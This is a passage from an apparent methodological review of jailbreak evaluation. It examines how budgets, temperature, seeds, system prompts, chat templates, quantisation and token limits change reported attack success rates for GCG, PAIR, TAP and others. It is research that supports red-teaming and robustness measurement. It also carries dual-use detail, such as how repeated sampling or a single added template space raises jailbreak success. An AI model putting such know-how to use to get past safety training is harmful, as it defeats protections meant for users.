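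Measuring attacks in FLOPs can also make a large model look more robust than it is. For GCG, the computation needed to reach a 50% success rate rose twentyfold between the 0.5B and 7B versions of Qwen2.5. Much of that rise may come from running the larger model, which takes up to about 15 times as much arithmetic per step. The larger model was also somewhat harder to break, as GCG's success rate fell from 99% to 73%. To account for model size, *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* divides FLOPs by the number of parameters when it compares models.

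The judge's compute also complicates the comparison. By the formula above, a judge with 8 billion parameters uses 32 trillion FLOPs to read 2,000 tokens, about eight times as much as a target of the same size uses to write 250 tokens. A real attacker could read the answer instead of running a judge. The published totals don't fit this calculation either, so the absolute figures need checking before anyone relies on them. Ehghaghi and colleagues give the judge's average input as 1,800 to 2,200 tokens, yet they report that templates reach 50% on the smallest model with 8.2 trillion FLOPs, less than one such judgement would use.

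For closed models there is a simpler obstacle, which is that outsiders usually don't know how many FLOPs a response takes.

Money and time are closest to what an attacker cares about, but they depend most on circumstances. Ehghaghi and colleagues needed 0.5 to 1 GPU-hours for a run of templates or PAIR on 200 requests, and 3 to 10 GPU-hours for ten steps of GCG. Faster hardware or better software would change those times without changing the attacks. Sampling many responses saves time only if the computer can generate them together. Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2025), in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, dropped the usual one-minute time limit for the BEAST attack because the limit made it incomparable with the others.

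Ehghaghi and colleagues argue that rankings by FLOPs also hold for money and time, up to a conversion factor. This is true only if the factor is the same for every attack. But API customers pay per token, not per FLOP, and usually can't get the gradients that GCG needs.

### Reading a curve of ASR against budget

Since no single budget suits every attacker, researchers can plot success rate against budget. The table gives points from four such curves by He and colleagues, averaged over five target models on 100 JailbreakBench requests.

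| Target calls | 1 | 5 | 10 | 30 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReNeLLM | 40.4% | 83.8% | 92.4% | 97.8% | 98.4% | 99.4% |
| TAP | 16.4% | 36.4% | 45.2% | 59.6% | 65.4% | 71.6% |
| Best-of-N | 9.2% | 27.2% | 38.4% | 59.6% | 68.8% | 78.6% |
| PAIR | 0.8% | 29.8% | 36.8% | 43.0% | 47.8% | 54.4% |

A reader who knows the attacker's budget should compare success rates at that budget. At ten calls, TAP beats Best-of-N by about seven percentage points. A reader who wants to know how many calls an attack needs to reach a given success rate should compare budgets at that rate. ReNeLLM passes 80% within five calls, while none of the other three attacks does so within 100.

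If two attacks' curves cross, a claim that one is stronger needs to specify a budget. Here, TAP and Best-of-N meet at 30 calls, and PAIR is ahead of Best-of-N at five calls but behind it at one and at ten. If one curve stays on top, as ReNeLLM's does, the claim holds for the range and budget unit plotted. ReNeLLM would not be on top everywhere if the same data were plotted against attacker calls.

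Which target model looks more robust can also depend on the attack budget. Ehghaghi and colleagues tested PAIR against Qwen3 4B and a version of it with additional safety training. The original model was more robust than the safety-trained one at low budgets but less robust at higher ones.

The slope at the end of a curve shows whether more budget would still help. Between 50 and 100 calls, Best-of-N gained about ten points and ReNeLLM gained one. A set of fixed templates stops improving once the attacker has tried them all, at least with greedy decoding. For other attacks, the curve may end only because the researchers stopped there. Ehghaghi and colleagues ran GCG for ten steps, and it finished behind PAIR on most of their models. Boreiko and colleagues, who also counted FLOPs but used HarmBench's settings for both attacks, found average rates of 28% for GCG and 13% for PAIR across ten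 models. The two studies also differed in their models, judge and system prompt, but a ten-step run could not have shown how GCG performs after hundreds of steps.

The average number of calls, often reported with a curve, depends on the call limit at which the curve ends. In the HarmBench test on Llama 3.1 8B, TAP averaged 16.2 calls per request. It failed on 8.5% of requests, and each failure used all 100 allowed calls, so failures contributed more than half of that average. Successful attacks averaged about 8.4 calls. With a limit of 1,000 calls, the same attack would probably succeed more often and average more calls per request, even if its first 100 calls were the same.

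## How much do temperature and random seeds matter?

Extra attempts help an attacker only if the target model's responses vary. Temperature controls how much they vary. The random seed, a number that starts the random number generator, determines which response the model gives. Published attacks use different temperatures. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) lists target model temperatures of 1.0 for the LAA attack, 0.7 for AutoDAN and 0 for PAIR.

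### What temperature does to the next token

Before choosing a token, a language model gives each candidate a score. If token i has the score zᵢ and the temperature is T, then

probability of token i = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

The lower the temperature T, the wider the gaps between token scores. Suppose a response to a harmful request can begin with one of three tokens: "I" (as in "I can't help") with a score of 4, "Sorry" with 3, and "Sure" with 1.

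| Temperature | "I" | "Sorry" | "Sure" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 87.9% | 11.9% | 0.2% |
| 1 | 70.5% | 25.9% | 3.5% |
| 2 | 54.7% | 33.1% | 12.2% |

The ranking of the tokens stays the same as the temperature rises, but the unlikely one becomes more probable. For another request, "Sure" might have the top score of 4 and the two refusals 3 and 1. Its probability would then fall from 100% at temperature 0 to 54.7% at temperature 2. Raising the temperature can therefore make an attack more likely to succeed on one request and less likely on another.

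Two other common settings exclude unlikely tokens. Top-k keeps only the k most probable tokens, and top-p keeps the smallest set whose probabilities add up to at least p. With top-k set to 2, "Sure" would not appear in the first example at any temperature.

### Why temperature 0 does not always repeat

Even at temperature 0, where the same prompt should always produce the same response, responses often differ. In *The Great Pretender*, Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) sent 20 harmless prompts ten times each to two commercial models at temperature 0. The exact-match rate was 98.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 58.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

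Even at temperature 0, the same prompt can produce different outputs because of rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. In an extreme case from Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, adding 0.1 to 10^20 and then subtracting 10^20 gives 0, because rounding wipes out the 0.1, while doing the subtraction first gives 0.1. The software adds numbers in a different order depending on the size of the batch, the group of requests that a server processes together, and the batch size depends on how many other people are using the server. A common explanation is instead that parallel processors finish in an unpredictable order, but the same matrix multiplication on the same GPU gave identical results 1,000 times in a row.

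These rounding differences are tiny and matter only when two tokens are almost equally likely. *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a recipe in which the next word is "eggs" with probability 0.500 or "butter" with probability 0.499. A rounding difference can change which word ranks first, and everything after that word may then differ too.

Outputs also vary under greedy decoding when researchers run models on their own machines. Chouldechova and colleagues set top-k to 1, which should be identical to greedy decoding, but two responses to the same request still diverged partway through a sentence. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* measured how greedy results varied across 12 combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size.

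A change in wording doesn't usually change the verdict, though. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) generated five greedy responses to each of 876 harmful requests, without any attack. Llama 3.1 8B gave five identical responses to 73.4% of the requests, and Qwen 2.5 7B to only 17.6%. But the judge's label (refusal, partial compliance or full compliance) changed for just 5.1% of requests with Llama and 9.2% with Qwen. Some of those changes came from the judge, which ran at a temperature of 1.0. It gave mixed labels on nine of the 154 requests for which Qwen's five responses were identical. A language-model judge isn't perfectly repeatable at temperature 0 either, because automated judging has the same batching problem (*How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, 2026).

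### The 49-configuration re-run

Huang and colleagues argued in their 2023 paper on Generation Exploitation that some decoding settings make a model more vulnerable. Their attack also drew many responses per request, so the settings and the number of attempts could each have raised the success rate. Chouldechova and colleagues re-ran the experiment to separate the two. They kept the 100 requests and the 49 decoding configurations, which vary temperature, top-k and top-p, but drew 49 responses to each request under each configuration instead of eight, for a total of 240,100 responses per model. They also added temperatures of 1.5 and 2.0, because the original experiment stopped at 1.0.

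On Llama 2 13B Chat, the one-shot rate stayed near 20% in every configuration except those with the highest temperatures. But the best-of-49 rate rose with temperature, top-k and top-p, so these settings had a large effect on how much an attacker could gain by trying again.

This happened because, as the temperature rose, many requests that had often succeeded became less likely to succeed, while others went from practically no chance of success to a slight one. These changes roughly cancelled out in the average success rate, but not in the best-of-49 rate. A request that succeeds half the time is almost certain to succeed at least once in 49 attempts, and one that succeeds 3% of the time also has a good chance.

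The three-token example can reproduce this. Suppose a test set has 100 requests, and the first token determines whether the model complies. "Sure" has the lowest score for 80 of the requests, as in the table above, and the highest for the other 20.

| Temperature | One-shot rate | Best-of-49 rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 18% | 28% |
| 1 | 17% | 86% |
| 2 | 21% | 99.9% |

Real responses depend on many tokens, so the true curves are less steep, but the pattern is the same. Temperature would seem hardly to matter if a paper reported only the one-shot column, but would seem to matter enormously if it reported only the other column.

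On Llama 2 7B Chat, the one-shot rate rose more clearly with temperature. Judge error could explain part of that rise, since very high temperatures tend to produce incoherent text and the classifier used as the judge seems to count some failed responses as successes. When Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the test on the 160 requests from Chu and colleagues' benchmark, the one-shot rate again changed little across configurations, while individual requests' success probabilities spread out as the temperature rose.

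### Target temperature and judge temperature

Monteuuis and colleagues varied the temperatures of both the target model and the judge. They tested Best-of-N, PAIR, TAP and Crescendo, which leads the target toward a harmful answer over several turns of conversation. The five target models came from Meta, Google and IBM and ranged from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. The judges were two sizes of Llama Guard, a safety classifier built on a language model. They did not run every combination of attack, target and judge, and the main results cover 11.

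They measure an all-of-k rate, which counts a request only if the judge labels the response harmful in all k evaluations. The table shows how much each setting changed the results when they evaluated finished attacks.

| Setting | Change | Effect on ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Target temperature | 0 to 1.0 | At most 18 points, in no consistent direction |
| Judge temperature | 0 to 1.0 | Falls by 15 to 54 points |
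| Harmful verdicts required | 1 to 10 | Falls by 12 to 24 points |
| Attack seed | Five seeds | Mostly up to 20 points, 50 in one case |

Crescendo's all-of-10 rate fell the most, from 86% with the judge at temperature 0 to 32% at temperature 1.0. The drop came from randomness in the judge's labels, not from less harmful responses. For example, if the judge gives "harmful" a probability of 60% for a borderline response, at temperature 0 it always picks the more likely label and so labels the response harmful in all ten evaluations. At temperature 1.0 it picks "harmful" 60% of the time, so the chance of ten in a row is only 0.6%.

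The paper contradicts itself about this result. Its abstract calls published success rates inflated, and its list of contributions says a higher judge temperature "inflates single-shot ASR by up to 54 percentage points". But the results section reports that rates fall, and the 54 points are a drop in an all-of-10 rate. Crescendo's single-shot rate could not have risen by 54 points, since it started at 86%. If the ten verdicts on each response are independent, an all-of-10 rate of 32% is compatible with any single-shot rate from 32% to 89%, so the single-shot rate may have fallen a long way or hardly changed.

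Monteuuis and colleagues' conclusion that a single verdict overstates success by 12 to 24 points is also debatable, because it assumes that the all-of-10 rate is correct. If the judge recognises a harmful response 90% of the time, that response has only a 35% chance of passing all ten evaluations. Requiring ten verdicts therefore excludes real successes as well as responses that passed by chance. Setting the judge's temperature to 0 makes its verdicts repeatable but not more accurate.

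Settings used while the attack searched for a prompt also mattered. When the search accepted a prompt only after ten harmful verdicts in a row instead of one, the final all-of-10 rate was 12 to 30 points higher. The judge's temperature during the search changed the rate by at most 8 points, except for Best-of-N with the larger judge, where the change was up to 30 points. The target's temperature during the search had no systematic effect on the smaller models, but on the 70-billion-parameter model the rate rose mildly with temperature, by at most 18 points.

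These results probably come from only ten requests. The results section gives that number, although the confidence intervals in an appendix are calculated for 1,000. Ten is more plausible because the requests are a subset of JailbreakBench, which has only 100 harmful requests. With five seeds, each configuration would have 50 attack runs, and Crescendo's drop from 86% to 32% would be from 43 successful runs to 16. A drop that large is unlikely to be due to chance. But for two rates near 50%, each from 50 independent runs, the 95% interval for the difference is about 20 points either way. The largest effect of target temperature, 18 points, could therefore be noise alone or a real effect of ten points plus noise.

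### Does target temperature need reporting?

Monteuuis and colleagues conclude that the target's temperature "need not be reported". That seems to contradict Chouldechova and colleagues, whose best-of-49 rates depended heavily on temperature.

Chouldechova and colleagues drew 49 new responses from the target model, whereas Monteuuis and colleagues took one response and had the judge evaluate it up to ten times. Monteuuis and colleagues state in their methods section that the repeated verdicts concern a fixed response, although their abstract describes a jailbreak prompt having to succeed on more than one attempt, which sounds like new responses. The results fit the methods section, because with the judge at temperature 0, the all-of-10 rate equalled the one-shot rate in every configuration. If the target had generated ten new responses at a temperature above 0, at least some would probably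 have failed.

In their test, then, the target's temperature could affect only a single response per run. Chouldechova and colleagues also found little effect on single responses from the 13B model, so the findings are compatible. The advice to leave out the temperature applies at most to one-shot rates, and a best-of-K rate is hard to interpret without knowing the temperature.

Omitting the temperature is risky even for one-shot success rates, and stating it takes only a few words. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* found that LAA's success rate against a model in its ordinary state rose from 2% at temperature 0 to 20% at temperature 1. This may not be a one-shot effect, because LAA's published results allow up to 10,000 attempts per request, but a reader who sees only "2%" or "20%" still can't tell which attack setting produced it. Temperature also affected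 how much success rates differed between personas assigned to the target model. As the temperature rose from 0, these differences shrank for LAA and grew for AutoDAN.

### How much a seed can change

A paper that uses one seed reports one result from a range of possible results. Larsen measured that range by generating responses with five seeds at each of four temperatures. The table gives the share of the 876 requests whose label changed at least once across the five seeds.

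| Temperature | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.1% | 4.9% | 9.2% | 12.0% |
| 0.3 | 12.7% | 9.9% | 15.4% | 17.6% |
| 0.7 | 17.2% | 11.3% | 20.1% | 18.6% |
| 1.0 | 23.6% | 12.6% | 22.8% | 18.4% |

Many of these changes were between refusal and partial compliance, which an ordinary ASR may not distinguish. Across all temperatures and seeds, the label changed for 24.9% of requests on average. Counting partial compliance as a refusal cut this to 11.4%, and counting it as full compliance cut it to 17.8%. The changes were also concentrated in certain kinds of request. Larsen classed a request as unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 responses had the same label. By that definition, 89% of copyright-related requests were unstable, compared with 22% of those about hacking and none of those about self-harm.

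The ASR varies much less than the individual labels because some requests change from failure to success while others change from success to failure. The size of the test set affects how much less it varies. If two requests out of ten are borderline and succeed half the time, while the other eight never change, the highest and lowest ASR across five seeds will differ by 15 percentage points on average. With 20 borderline requests out of 100, the average gap is about 5 points.

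Small test sets could therefore explain most of the seed effect that Monteuuis and colleagues found. With ten requests, a different outcome on one request changes a seed's result by ten points. Their unusually large spread of 50 points, for Best-of-N with the larger judge, is a difference of five requests. They recommend averaging over at least three seeds when the absolute rate matters. This reduces the noise from seeds but not the error from having only ten requests.

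The number of seeds needed also depends on temperature. For Llama 3.1 8B, Larsen compared the label from a single response with the majority label from five. The two agreed for 98.7% of requests at temperature 0, 92.8% at 0.7 and 90.3% at 1.0. Using three responses instead of one raised agreement at temperature 1.0 to 94.8%. These numbers are for plain requests, and testing an attack that pushes more requests toward the borderline could require more seeds.

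A majority label is also the wrong target for a best-of-K rate. If a model complies with a request once in 20 responses on average, the majority label is "refusal", and a single response will agree with it 95% of the time. An attacker with 20 attempts would still have a 64% chance of succeeding at least once.

### One hundred responses at an ordinary temperature

Chouldechova and colleagues saw their largest effects at temperatures that few people use. Nguyen and colleagues chose a temperature of 0.8, the default in Ollama, a popular program for running open models. With 100 responses to each plain request, Llama 2 7B's best-of-100 rate was 100% when judged by a list of refusal phrases, 80% by the Generation Exploitation classifier, 50% by Qwen3 and about 42% by the researchers' informal reading.

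The 100% means only that each request got at least one response without a listed refusal phrase. Some responses were incoherent text containing words from the request. If one in 20 responses to each request avoided every listed phrase by accident, more than 99% of requests would pass within 100 attempts. A higher temperature probably makes such responses more common.

The manual figure is the most believable of the four. The researchers report that they mostly agreed with Qwen3 on the cases it had marked as successes.

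Every run used a temperature of 0.8, so this test shows that an attacker doesn't need an unusual temperature to benefit from repetition, but it doesn't measure the effect of temperature. The listed settings include a seed of 0, but the seed presumably changed between calls, because a fixed seed would normally produce nearly the same response 100 times and the responses evidently varied.

### Greedy decoding as a control

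Greedy decoding (temperature 0) removes most of the randomness from a comparison, so if two prompts get different results, the prompts are probably the reason. It also takes little compute, since one response per request is nearly enough.

Greedy decoding seems to be a fair substitute for sampling when measuring one-shot success rates. *Tail-Aware Adversarial Attacks*, by Beyer and colleagues, compared greedy responses with single sampled ones across four attacks and four small open models. The success rates were 16.43% for greedy decoding and 14.07% for sampling (p = 0.063). The paper reports no significant difference, but this doesn't show that the rates are equal. The 95% interval for the gap runs from about zero to 5 percentage points, so greedy decoding may give slightly higher rates, but a large difference is unlikely.

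Testing with greedy decoding can't measure how often an attack succeeds when people repeat a request. Suppose one model has a 1% chance of giving a harmful response to each request, and another never gives one. Both would score 0% under greedy decoding, but after 100 sampled attempts per request, the first would have an ASR of about 63%. In Beyer and colleagues' tests, the BEAST attack on Llama 3.1 8B had a success rate of 21% with one sampled response and 52% with 50.

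Joshi and colleagues object to deterministic testing for this reason, and argue that it systematically underestimates rare, dangerous outputs. They prefer "distributional reproducibility", meaning that a repeated test should find harmful responses at about the same frequency, even if the responses themselves differ. That is a sensible standard for an ASR. If two evaluators each draw 100 responses at temperature 0.8, they should get a similar share of successes.

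Nguyen and colleagues treat greedy decoding as a useful control, but not as the only test when the deployed model samples its responses. An evaluator could run each prompt once at temperature 0 to compare attacks, then draw many responses at the temperature the deployed model uses. If an application runs at temperature 0, the greedy result is the relevant one, apart from the small variation that batching causes.

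Larsen recommends low temperatures for safety-critical applications because they make refusals more consistent, but they also make harmful answers more consistent. If an attacker finds a prompt that works at temperature 0, it will keep working almost every time. In Larsen's tests, the rate of full compliance was lowest, 3.0%, at temperature 1.0, possibly because the responses were less coherent.

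## How much do the system prompt, chat template and precision matter?

Temperature and seed affect how a model samples its words. The system prompt and chat template change the model's input, and precision changes the stored values of its weights.

### What the model receives

Suppose someone types "Suggest a soup for a cold evening" into a program running Llama 2. The software first adds a marker for the start of the text and another that opens the user's instruction. If there is a system prompt, it comes next, between two markers of its own. The request follows, and then a marker that closes the instruction. The model continues from there, as it was trained to do when answering.

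The researchers behind *Unraveling LLM Jailbreaks Through Safety Knowledge Neurons* (2025) noticed that the choice of system prompt changed the results of both attacks and defences, so they copied their prompts from an earlier paper. The paper prints the prompts it used for two models. Llama 2's runs to about 80 words and tells the model to avoid harmful, unethical or illegal content, while Vicuna's has 23 words and asks only for helpful, detailed and polite answers. A test that uses these two prompts therefore compares Llama 2 with safety instructions to Vicuna without them.

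### One attack in six configurations

Beyer and colleagues tested several of these settings by running GCG for 250 steps against Llama 3.1 8B on the first 100 HarmBench requests. As in their Llama 2 runs, they counted an attack as successful if it worked at any step. Their reference configuration used Meta's recommended chat template, a strict filter on the tokens GCG may use, and 16-bit weights. Each of the other configurations differed from it in one setting. The Hugging Face template is the default in Transformers, a widely used library for running open models, and nanoGCG is a popular implementation of the attack. The intervals below treat the runs as unpaired.

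| Configuration | ASR | Difference from reference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 77% | | |
| Hugging Face default template | 85% | +8 points | −3 to 19 |
| nanoGCG's token filter | 78% | +1 | −11 to 13 |
| Non-ASCII characters allowed | 73% | −4 | −16 to 8 |
| 8-bit weights | 71% | −6 | −18 to 6 |
| No system message | 47% | −30 | −43 to −17 |

Only the missing system message produced a difference clearly larger than sampling error. All six runs used the same 100 requests, so a paired test might detect smaller differences, but that requires the result for each request. The 8-point difference would be significant under McNemar's test if the two configurations disagreed on at most 12 requests. The 6-point difference would be significant only if its two configurations disagreed on exactly six, all in the same direction. GCG's search is partly random, so even two runs of the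 same configuration might disagree on that many.

Beyer and colleagues write that the 8-bit model had a "14% lower" success rate, but that is the difference between 85% and 71%, which also includes the switch from the Hugging Face template to Meta's. With Meta's template in both runs, the 8-bit model's rate is six points lower. They also write that the 85% run used the official GCG token filter, but in their results table they list it with the strict one.

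The 14-point difference is between the highest (85%) and lowest (71%) of the five rates measured with a system message, and its interval of 3 to 25 points doesn't account for picking the two extremes. Even if all five configurations had a true rate of 77%, and each was tested on a separate list of 100 requests, the highest and lowest measured rates would differ by about 10 points on average. The experiment is therefore much stronger evidence about the system message than about templates and precision, for which it is weak.

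Surprisingly, the attack did much worse without a system message. A system message need not contain any safety rules, as Vicuna's shows, so removing one doesn't necessarily remove protection. Beyer and colleagues don't explain the result, but they use it to argue that researchers should include a system prompt where the developer's instructions call for one. A researcher who forgot it here would have reported 47% and made the model look much safer than it is in its recommended configuration.

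### A misplaced whitespace token

GCG searches for a suffix that makes the model likely to begin its response with a chosen target string, such as "Sure, here is". The string's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so a single very unlikely token makes the whole string unlikely.

Llama 2 starts each response with a whitespace token. The tokenizer, which converts text into tokens, doesn't add this token to the target string, even with the correct chat template, so the researcher has to insert it by hand.

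Suppose the model gives the whitespace token a probability of 99% and then gives "Sure" a probability of 10%. A target that starts with the whitespace token has a probability of about 10% up to and including "Sure". If the researcher leaves the whitespace token out, "Sure" has to come first, where it shares the remaining 1% with all the other tokens. If it gets a tenth of that, its probability is 0.1%, and the loss that GCG minimizes, the negative logarithm of the probability, rises from 2.3 to 6.9. The search now has to make the whitespace token less likely before it can make progress on the words, and Beyer and colleagues say that moving probability away from whitespace is much harder than moving it between ordinary text tokens.

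GCG succeeded on 91% of 100 requests to Llama 2 7B with the whitespace token in place and on 63% of the same requests without it. Both runs left out the system prompt, as the model's recommended setup does. The 28-point drop has an interval of 17 to 39 points, so sampling error can't explain it.

This mistake is hard to notice because the code runs without an error and the whitespace usually disappears when software converts the tokens back into text, so the target looks the same. Beyer and colleagues advise researchers to compare the model's output with the target token by token. The mistake mainly affects attacks that force a particular sequence of tokens, such as GCG. PAIR depends much less on a target string, so a comparison of the two on Llama 2 could favour PAIR because of one missing token.

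The wording of the target can cause a similar problem. Nearly all the targets supplied with HarmBench begin with "Sure, here". Beyer and colleagues measured the loss on an opening like this, meaning how unlikely it was, when various models answered a harmless request for a blog post about a programming library. The loss differed widely between models and was extremely high for many versions with extra safety training. It is harder for GCG to produce the target from a model that rarely starts its answers this way, even if the model is no better at refusing.

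### Token sequences that nobody can type

GCG chooses tokens directly, but a user of a chat program can only type text, and some token sequences can't be produced by typing. The clearest examples contain control tokens, such as the chat template's markers. Others are impossible because of how tokenizers merge characters. If a suffix ends with the token "foot" and the next token is "ball", a tokenizer with a single token for "football" will use that token when it reads the typed text, so the model receives a different sequence from the one GCG tested.

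nanoGCG tries to catch these cases by converting the suffix into text and back, and checking that the tokens stay the same. Beyer and colleagues found that this misses merges across the boundary between the suffix and the rest of the prompt. It also misses control tokens that the developer added to the tokenizer later. They report that HarmBench's implementation often lets impossible sequences through as well.

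In the test on Llama 3.1 8B, the attack success rate was 78% with nanoGCG's filter and 77% with the strict filter. The weaker filter did not clearly raise the success rate, though the data are compatible with a difference of ten percentage points. The fault still matters to anyone reusing the attack prompts, because some may not work when typed. Beyer and colleagues recommend that attack software store each prompt as a string that a user could send.

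### Chat templates on other models

Researchers often have to guess which template a model was trained with. *Single Character Perturbations Break LLM Alignment* (2024) looked at eight open models. Only four had papers that described the chat template used in fine-tuning, and only five had a template configuration in their Hugging Face upload. The study also found that adding one space to the end of the template could get around a model's safety training. An evaluator copying a template by hand could easily add a space by accident, weaken the target model, and count the result as a success for the attack.

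Leaving out the template altogether changes the test even more. *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning* (2024) fine-tuned Llama 2 on school mathematics problems, then tested its safety with several formats, some with markers around the user's instruction and others in plain text. Fine-tuning made the model less safe in every format, but it was generally safer in the formats with markers.

*Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) found a similar pattern in distilled models, which are trained to imitate the answers of other models. It compared each distilled model with its original version, once with the chat template and once without. Distillation reduced safety in both formats, but by different amounts. In these two studies, the template affected how much safety the models lost through training, but not whether they became less safe.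 The template would therefore also affect a comparison between a paper that used it and one that didn't.

### Does a system prompt make attacks easier or harder?

System prompts written for safety usually lower jailbreak success rates. In *JailbreakRadar* (2025), the published version of their 2024 benchmark, Chu, Liu and colleagues tested one such method, Self-Reminder, which places a safety reminder before and after the user's request. Averaged across the target models, it lowered the success rate of all 16 attacks by 3 to 9 percentage points. GCG fell from 57% to 51% and PAIR from 64% to 57%. An average across models can, however, hide a single model that became easier to attack.

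The wording of the system prompt may make a larger difference. In *RAID* (2025), COLD-Attack, an existing attack, had a success rate of 50% on Llama 2 7B with a basic system prompt and 20% with a more complex one. The certainty of this drop depends on how many requests were tested. The paper's rates for four attacks under the basic prompt are all multiples of ten, which would fit a very small test. The 95% interval for the 30-point drop would be 12 to 48 points with 50 requests, but would include zero with ten.

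Adding safety text may also raise the ASR. *SoK* (Hong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested Robust Prompt Optimization (RPO), which adds safety text tuned by an optimiser, on five open models with 20 attacks and 100 requests. With RPO, the average ASR rose from 37.9% to 41.2%, an increase of 3.3 points (95% interval 2.1 to 4.3). There was no clear change under another judge, so the average effect is small and its direction uncertain.

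RPO's effects on particular attacks were much larger than its small average effect. It lowered the success rates of two attacks, GPTFUZZER and a few-shot attack, by about 36 points each, and raised those of four others, including GCG and ReNeLLM, by between 15 and 26 points. Across all the attacks, 17.7% of responses changed from safe to harmful. The overall success rate rose by only about three points, so about 14% or 15% must have changed from harmful to safe, which means nearly a third of the verdicts changed. Some would probably have changed anyway, because the attacks that search for a prompt ran again against the defended model.

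These results don't show that adding a system prompt consistently makes a model safer. Ordinary safety reminders seem to help a little on average. An optimised safety text helped against some attacks but made others more effective, and on Llama 3.1 the attack worked better with a system message. A researcher therefore can't correct a published rate for a missing system prompt by adding or subtracting a fixed number of points.

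Comparing two or three system prompts also gives little evidence of how much ASRs vary across real applications, where companies write their own prompts. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) uses a design that could measure this variation. It pairs one model, Gemma 3 4B, with 100 system prompts and sends 2,622 attack prompts to each pairing. The system prompts cover realistic uses such as safety rules, personas, output formats and specialised topics. The study treats each pairing as a separate target, which is a sensible way to think about ASRs in general because an attacker faces the model and its instructions together.

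### Lower-precision weights

A model with 8 billion parameters needs about 16 gigabytes of memory if each weight is stored in 16 bits. Quantisation uses fewer bits per weight. Using 8 bits halves the memory but rounds each weight to one of 256 values, which slightly changes the model's outputs.

Researchers disagree about whether quantisation makes jailbreaks easier. *MOMAT* (2026), which proposes a defence for quantised models, calls them "especially vulnerable". It argues that compression distorts the model's internal representation of a prompt, so a harmful request can look harmless. *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* (2025) compared quantisation methods on Qwen 2.5 models under 12 attacks and concluded that compressing activations, the values a model computes as it processes text, "acts as a natural defense".

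The six-point drop that Beyer and colleagues measured suggests greater safety but is too uncertain to be conclusive. In an unpaired test, each configuration would need about 410 requests for the confidence interval around a difference of that size to exclude zero, slightly more than the 400 text requests in HarmBench.

A lower ASR on a quantised model also wouldn't necessarily mean that the model refuses more. Rounding may make the gradients that GCG relies on less useful for its search. A compressed model may also fail to follow a complicated attack prompt. Hong and colleagues saw this in small models at ordinary precision. Ministral 8B gave harmful answers to 55% of the plain requests but to only 25% on average after 16 attacks had transformed them, partly because it couldn't interpret some of the transformed requests. Testing a quantised model on plain requests and simple templates as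 well as GCG would help to distinguish better refusal from a failed search or a failure to interpret the prompt.

### Response length

Evaluators usually set a maximum number of tokens for each response. *HarmBench* found in 2024 that this limit could change the ASR by up to 30% when evaluators judged responses by checking them against a list of refusal phrases. Earlier papers had used different limits, so *HarmBench* called comparisons between them "effectively meaningless".

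With greedy decoding and a judge that searches the whole response for refusal phrases, a higher token limit can lower the success rate but not raise it. The longer response starts with the same text as the shorter one, so it contains every refusal phrase in the shorter one and possibly more. For example, if a model begins to comply but adds 200 tokens later that it can't help with illegal activities, the judge counts the response as a success under a 100-token limit but as a failure under a 500-token limit.

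If the judge looks for harmful content, though, a short token limit can lower the measured success rate. Some responses open with a refusal and then give the instructions anyway, and a short limit cuts off the harmful part. *HarmBench* included such responses when it tested its classifier and counted them as successes. It set the limit at 512 tokens, where its measured success rate had stabilized.

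Many researchers, including Hong and colleagues, have kept that number, but there is still no common standard. Some papers fix how many tokens the target model generates, and others fix how many the judge reads. Beyer and colleagues prefer to let the model finish and judge the whole response, because that is what a user would see. This also avoids a problem with newer models that reason before they answer. If the reasoning counts toward a 512-token limit, the response may end before the answer begins, and the judge will probably record the attack as a failure. A paper that tests such a model needs to state the limit and whether reasoning counts toward it.

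### Reasoning effort

Many recent models let the user set how much reasoning the model does before answering. OpenAI's open gpt-oss models, for example, offer low, medium and high effort. More reasoning could help a model notice that a request is harmful, or it could give an attack more opportunities to influence the model.

*Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025), from OpenAI, found that the company's reasoning models tended to be more vulnerable when they had less computation for reasoning. *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (2025) found that more reasoning computation also made smaller open models notably more robust to prompt injection, where instructions hidden in other material take over the model, and to attempts to extract secret information. Those threats are different from jailbreaks, so the second result may not carry over.

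*Strong but Brittle* (2025) tested jailbreaks on gpt-oss and found that reasoning effort had little effect on their success. Two attacks succeeded more than 85% of the time at low, medium and high effort. A third, weaker attack also had about the same success rate at each level. The first two rates were too high to rise much at lower effort, but they show that high effort didn't stop these attacks. The weaker attack is better evidence that effort made little difference, because its rate could have risen or fallen. OpenAI's results came from different models and attacks, so both findings can be correct.

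The effect can also reverse depending on which text the evaluator judges. *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* found that more reasoning made models less robust if the attacker could read the reasoning as well as the answer. One likely reason is that longer reasoning gives harmful or secret material more chances to appear, much as extra attempts give an attack more chances to succeed in a best-of-K rate. Two evaluators could therefore run the same model at the same reasoning effort and reach opposite conclusions if one judged only the final answer and the other also judged the reasoning.

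Naming the effort level doesn't fully describe the test either, because how much a model reasons also depends on the prompt. The OpenAI researchers tried an attack designed to make models reason less. In most cases the amount of reasoning hardly changed, but o1-mini reasoned much less under the attack and became more vulnerable. Reporting the average number of reasoning tokens, with and without the attack, would show whether the model reasoned as much as expected at that setting.

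## How much do the judge and its instructions matter?

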